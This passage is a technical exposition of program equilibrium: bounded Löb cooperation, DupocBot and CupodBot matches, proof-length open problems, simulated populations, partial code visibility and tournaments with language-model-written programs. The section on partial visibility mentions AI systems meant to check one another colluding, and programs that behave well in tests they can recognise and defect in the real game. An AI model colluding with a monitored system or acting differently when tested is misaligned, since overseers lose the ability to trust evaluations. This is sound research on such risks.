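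With a reward of $100, for example, the best policy is to take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1. This yields $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. But an agent that chooses after learning the bit always takes the $10 and gets nothing more. If the bit is 0, the prediction earns it nothing. If the bit is 1, it wants the predictor to expect it to take the $5 when the bit is 0, but nothing it does now affects that expectation. Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping secrets. People who have nothing to hide sometimes refuse to answer a question, so that their silence won't give them away when they do have something to hide.

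If the bit came from a coin toss, the agent could solve the problem by going back to its initial probabilities, or prior. In standard probability theory, an agent's current beliefs are its prior combined with everything it has observed, so it can leave out one observation and choose the policy that looked best without it. A logical inductor's beliefs don't have this structure. Its early probabilities are rough guesses that may contradict each other, its later ones come from further calculation, and no prior combined with the results of those calculations would give its present beliefs.

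*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) records attempts to construct a logical prior. One attempt gives each complete theory of arithmetic, including inconsistent ones, a "quality", which is the probability that the theory passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A theory in which a distant digit of π is wrong could pass nearly all the checks. But this only ranks the theories. Omega also needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were different, and the attempt ran into trouble at that step.

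Policy selection doesn't need a prior because it uses the inductor's beliefs at the chosen moment. The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to calculate by then. A programmer can make the agent pay for easier digits by moving the decision earlier. To pay even for 2 + 2 = 4, the agent would have to choose its policy before it could add. But choosing earlier also means relying on beliefs that give weight to many other false claims.

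One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed instead that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but accept whatever it calculates. It would pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit of π. Thinking would never count against it, so it would have no reason to commit before thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some money to Omega. The post's author replied that other agents may not follow the same rule. A rival can still commit to going straight and wait for the commenter's agent to work this out.

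## Which results survive when computation is limited or code is only partly visible?

FairBot uses a halting oracle to find out whether a proof exists, so nobody can build it. A program that runs on a real computer must eventually stop searching, and it may see only part of its rival's code. Two FairBots still cooperate under a limit on proof length if the limit is high enough. But some of PrudentBot's results then depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

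### Löb's theorem with a length limit

DupocBot(*k*) ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot restricted to proofs of at most *k* symbols. The limit counts symbols rather than lines because a line can be arbitrarily long. If *k* is tiny, DupocBot(*k*) defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short.

It is harder to see what two copies with a large limit do. The argument that two FairBots cooperate relies on the fact that if PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable in PA. The second proof has to show that the first is valid, so it may be longer. A proof that DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy might therefore need more than *k* symbols however large *k* is, in which case both copies would defect.

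Andrew Critch ruled this out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let P(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose PA proves, for all *k* at once, that if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then P(*k*) is true. By Critch's theorem, PA then proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The theorem holds because one general proof covers every value of *k*. To apply it to a particular *k*, we only have to write in that value, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *k* binary digits, or 333 for a limit of 10<sup>100</sup> symbols.

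Let P(*k*) be "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy", and let *g* be much larger than log<sub>2</sub> *k* but much smaller than *k*, such as the square of log<sub>2</sub> *k*. A version of the diagonal lemma provides a sentence L(*k*) that means "if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g* symbols, then P(*k*)". For large *k*, PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g* symbols. PA can check that proof, and the check is still much shorter than *k*.
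2. Combining the check with the meaning of L(*k*) gives a proof of P(*k*), also shorter than *k*.
3. DupocBot(*k*) finds this proof and cooperates, so P(*k*) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g* symbols, then P(*k*). This is what L(*k*) means, so PA has proved L(*k*) for all large *k* at once.
5. Writing a particular *k* into this general proof adds only about log<sub>2</sub> *k* symbols, so L(*k*) does have a proof of at most *g* symbols. P(*k*) follows.

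Step 1 requires a guarantee that checking a proof doesn't take vastly more symbols than the proof. Critch's later paper with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell assumed that the length of the check is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues fixed a specific proof system and proved a weaker guarantee for it, which lets the check grow as the 16th power of the proof's length. This is enough because any fixed power of log *k* eventually falls far below *k*. The guarantee accounts for 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of their Lean formalisation, most of which AI agents wrote. The argument shows that a threshold for *k* exists but doesn't give its value.

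Critch also proved a version for programs with different texts and different limits. A proof about the rival has to mention the rival's source, which contains the rival's limit and so gets longer as that limit rises. Each program therefore allows itself extra symbols, depending on the length of the rival's source. For example, if checking a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length, an allowance of seven times the square of the source's length is enough. Any two programs that cooperate if they find a proof within their limit plus this allowance will cooperate with each other once both limits are high enough.

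### Surprises and open problems

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two copies of DupocBot would do when they play each other. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly expected the search to run out and the two copies to defect.

CupodBot(*k*), or "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two moves swapped. It defects only after proving that its rival will defect, so it never exploits anyone. Two copies with a large limit still defect against each other, as they do with no limit. With a limit of ten symbols they would cooperate, because neither could find a proof. More computing power therefore lowers each copy's score from 2 points to 1.

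Critch, Dennis and Russell warn that if two organisations cooperate only because they can't predict each other well, opening their inner workings to each other may lead both to defect. They recommend that such organisations adopt rules more like DupocBot's before opening up.

The results don't require certainty about the rival's move. A program can look for a proof that its rival cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperate with probability *q*. If *q* is at least 1/2 and the search limit is large, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* = 0.95.

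The paper lists ten open problems. Three ask for the outcome of a particular match, such as DupocBot against CupodBot. Another asks whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs. Two concern a form of provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths, and software that would use it to calculate how high each program's limit must be. The others are:

- whether Löb's theorem has a more intuitive proof, in which a whole proof refers to itself
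- when a population that contains DupocBots evolves to reward cooperation that is easy to verify
- whether two DupocBots with a cleverer search could finish on an ordinary computer
- how to write a program for a game with a third move, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than defecting.

A cleverer search could be much faster. If the first text that each DupocBot tried were the proof of their mutual cooperation, both would stop almost at once.

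### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that when DupocBot and CupodBot play each other with large limits, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. One might argue that the programs must make opposite moves because they are mirror images. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects.

Proof lengths may depend on which move a statement is about. If 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection, a statement about one move might have a shorter proof than the same statement with the moves swapped. One program's search could then find a proof within its length limit while the search with the moves swapped failed.

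Duclaux and colleagues removed the difficulty by choosing a symmetric proof system. They added two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then produces another valid proof of the same length.

The programs need similar treatment, because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and swapping the symbols for the moves doesn't change that number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by a formula that rebuilds it from the two symbols and a number it shares with its mirror image. Swapping the symbols in this formula gives the formula for the mirror image.

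With this system, a search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does, so swapping the moves in both programs swaps both moves in the outcome. Swapping the moves in DupocBot and CupodBot turns each program into the other, so their moves against each other must be opposite. Since DupocBot can't be exploited, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every *k*, not just large ones.

The proof covers only this proof system, whereas the original problem didn't specify one. The outcome probably doesn't depend on the system, though, because the unlimited versions of the two programs produce the same outcome. By the level method used for modal agents, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at level 0, but at every higher level DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

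Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example in the 2022 paper involving DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my rival defects". The paper gave mutual cooperation as the outcome against CooperateBot, but with a large limit DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes the conditional true because its premise is false. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the conditional therefore has a proof, and DIMCID finds it. This is the same kind of spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem. The result also settles another of the three matches, because DupocBot can never prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect.

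### The cost of proving that a search failed

Löb's theorem helps when a program cooperates because its search for a proof succeeds. Cooperation that depends on a failed search is harder to prove. CupodTrollBot, for example, looks for a proof of at most *k* symbols that its rival's text is exactly CupodBot(*k*)'s. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot(*k*) the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot(*k*) cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit of *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate.

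A complete record of the failed search would be a proof, but it would have to cover every text of up to *k* symbols. A shorter proof may exist in some cases, but no general method can always certify a failed search within the same limit. This simplified version of a program from Duclaux and colleagues shows why:

```
def anti_bot():
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "anti_bot() returns D":
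        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If the search found a proof that `anti_bot()` returns D, the program would return C, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. So the search fails and the program returns D, but every proof that it returns D has more than *k* symbols. Any proof that the search fails can be extended in a few steps to a proof that the program returns D, so a proof that the search fails can't be much shorter than *k* symbols and may be far longer.

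The extra length such proofs need is connected to a problem about consistency. Let Con(*n*) be the sentence "no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction". PA can prove Con(*n*) for any particular *n*, despite Gödel's theorem, because there are only finitely many texts of that length to check. In work from 1979 and 1986, Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least *n*<sup>ε</sup> symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether about *n* symbols are enough the bounded consistency problem, and they know of no answer for the proof system used here.

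Any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few more steps, so a proof that a search found no proof of some false sentence also shows that no contradiction exists up to about the same length. If DupocBot(*k*) could prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails, then Con(*n*), the statement that no contradiction has a proof of up to *n* symbols, would have a proof of about *n* symbols, with *n* close to *k*. The two programs cooperate if the proof that the search fails fits within DupocBot's limit; otherwise DupocBot defects against a cooperator. Nobody has determined which happens.

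The same uncertainty affects PrudentBot. A limited version of it answers one of the ten open problems, but both of its checks use the limit *k*. To cooperate with DupocBot(*k*), it has to prove that DupocBot(*k*) defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. If that proof fits within *k* symbols, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies. Otherwise it defects against both, and they defect too. The unlimited PrudentBot avoided this problem by using the stronger system PA+1 for its second check.

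A much higher limit for the second check should have a similar effect. If DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails, the complete record of that search fits within the higher limit. If the search succeeds, it has found a proof of something false, so PA proves everything. The second check succeeds in both cases, and a short proof can show this without determining which case holds. DupocBot could therefore predict PrudentBot's cooperation within its own smaller limit.

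The third match among the open problems is CupodBot against CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my rival cooperates". Duclaux and colleagues reduced the outcome of this match to two questions about whether a proof fits within the limit. Each question is at least as hard as the bounded consistency problem.

### Equilibria among eight programs

To find out which programs do well together, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a game in which each author chooses one of eight programs:

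| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates |
| DefectBot | always defects |
| TitForTatBot | runs the rival against CooperateBot and copies its move |
| DBot | runs the rival against DefectBot and makes the opposite move |
| OBot | cooperates only if the rival cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects if the rival cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the rival cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
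| DupocBot(*k*) | defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation |
| CupodBot(*k*) | cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection |

The payoffs differ slightly from those used so far. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The limit *k* is large and the same for both proof-searching programs.

Lean checked the outcome of every match except DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot, which depend on the bounded consistency problem. Both bots cooperate because DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails. For the main results, the researchers assumed that DupocBot can't prove that the search fails within its limit, so it defects and gets a payoff of 3.

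*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another Lean formalisation of this kind of game. It covers nine programs and the 45 pairings among them, including each program with its own copy. People first wrote the proofs by hand, and an AI system then reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help, starting from descriptions of the strategies in ordinary language. The resulting game has many cooperative equilibria that the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks.

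Authors may choose among programs at random, so the eight-program game has infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues listed the 21 extreme ones, which are the corner points from which mixing produces all the rest. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Average payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
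| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Mutual defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each author chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. For example, an author in such an equilibrium might choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, so it averages 2 against this mixture, the same as a program that cooperates with both. If the author moved any probability from DupocBot to CooperateBot, DefectBot would do better than the cooperating program.

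To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together. These three always cooperate with one another, so once the other programs have disappeared, they all earn the same and none displaces the others. DupocBot survived in every population, with a final share of at least 15%.

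Most populations still reach full cooperation when the setup changes, though not always all of them. If DupocBot can instead certify the failed searches, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot's exact text lowers the share from 100% to 97.5%. The program that targets DupocBot cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot payoffs that DupocBot doesn't get. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image to these ten programs brings the share back to 100%.

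These figures depend on the small sets of programs that the researchers chose. None of the sets includes PrudentBot, which would exploit CooperateBot. The simulations don't test Critch, Dennis and Russell's earlier suggestion that such programs could drive CooperateBot out of a population, which would also make it harder for DefectBot to survive. The simulations don't penalize programs for the enormous amount of computing that a proof search requires, either.

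### Seeing only part of the code

Real players rarely see each other's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues study partial visibility because AI systems meant to check one another might collude, and they model collusion as mutual cooperation. In their model, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program it faces, instead of the rival's source code. A rule fixed in advance determines which list each possible rival produces. At one extreme the list identifies the rival with certainty, and at the other it is the same for every rival.

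Partial information about code does not necessarily help the players cooperate. Suppose each program receives only the character count of its rival's code. An author could replace a cooperating program with a defecting one of the same length, and the rival would respond as before. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit, any information it might receive and any move they want, some other program makes that move and looks the same to the rival.

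If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomising lead to exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the proof, one player in an equilibrium switches to an indistinguishable program that makes the best reply to the rival's move. The rival's move doesn't change, so the switch would be profitable unless the original move was already a best reply. No switch is profitable in equilibrium, so each player must already be making a best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Information about a program's code can therefore support cooperation only if it reveals something about how the program behaves.

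Testing a program without seeing its code can run into the same problem. If the program can distinguish the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game, so the tester can't use the results to predict its real move.

To measure what happens between the two extremes, the researchers adapted the eight programs to uncertain information. Each adapted program evaluates every possible rival separately, and cooperates if the rivals it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. A higher α makes the program cooperate in fewer cases. Unlike the original, the adapted DupocBot can be exploited, because misleading information can make it cooperate with a defector.

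Transparency is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the rival's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves an average of 1.5 bits missing. The researchers tried two kinds of information. Behavioural information makes it hard to distinguish programs that act alike against the other programs, while syntactic information does the same for programs with similar source code.

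For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium:

| Caution α | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly at the threshold. With behavioural information and α at 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ended there. Below the threshold, populations defect, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural information, where they keep cycling and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

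In these experiments, a program with maximum caution (α = 1) that would defect against DefectBot needs complete transparency to cooperate. Anything less leaves some probability that the rival is DefectBot, so the program refuses to cooperate.

The single threshold depends on the assumption that DupocBot can't certify failed searches. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and return as it increases further. Duclaux and colleagues didn't prove that more transparency always helps. More transparency lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes the information they respond to, and so may change their moves.

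### Tournaments and language models

Reading the rival's code brought little advantage in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that Alex Mennen ran on LessWrong in 2013, with 21 submitted programs. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their rivals' code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time.

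Luck had a large effect on the scores. Three equivalent entries, which always cooperated, scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which put the original winner third with 34.95. The new leader, with 37.08, recognised simple cooperators and cooperated with them. Against all other programs it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that rivals that simulated it more than once might run out of time and get nothing. The program in second place, with 36.15, copied its rival's move if the rival passed a test of reproducing its own source correctly. Its author had expected many similar entries and much mutual cooperation, but the program never cooperated in the original tournament.

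The theory shows that certain programs are best replies to each other. It doesn't show that they do well against whatever people submit, so the tournament doesn't contradict it. DupocBot would have gained nothing from its search against entries that moved at random. Several participants said that the sophisticated entries were designed to play other sophisticated entries but mostly met simple ones. One expected the random programs to lose badly in a second tournament, because a program that ignores its rival is easy to detect and defect against.

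Language models can now write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do from its code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

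They then had a model write programs for two players, who could rewrite them after each of ten matches. The programs examined their rival's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. However, the model could read the rival's previous program before each rewrite, and about 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to it. In effect, the model read the rival's code instead of the program doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and relied on strategies like tit for tat. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could respond to its rival's earlier moves. These experiments therefore don't show whether language models would find programs like DupocBot for a game with a single round.

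Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a model repeatedly rewrite its program as a best reply to the other player's source code. This worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents have to gather food together, where players gain by adapting to each other. In Chicken, however, a rival could exploit this method by submitting HawkBot and never changing it.
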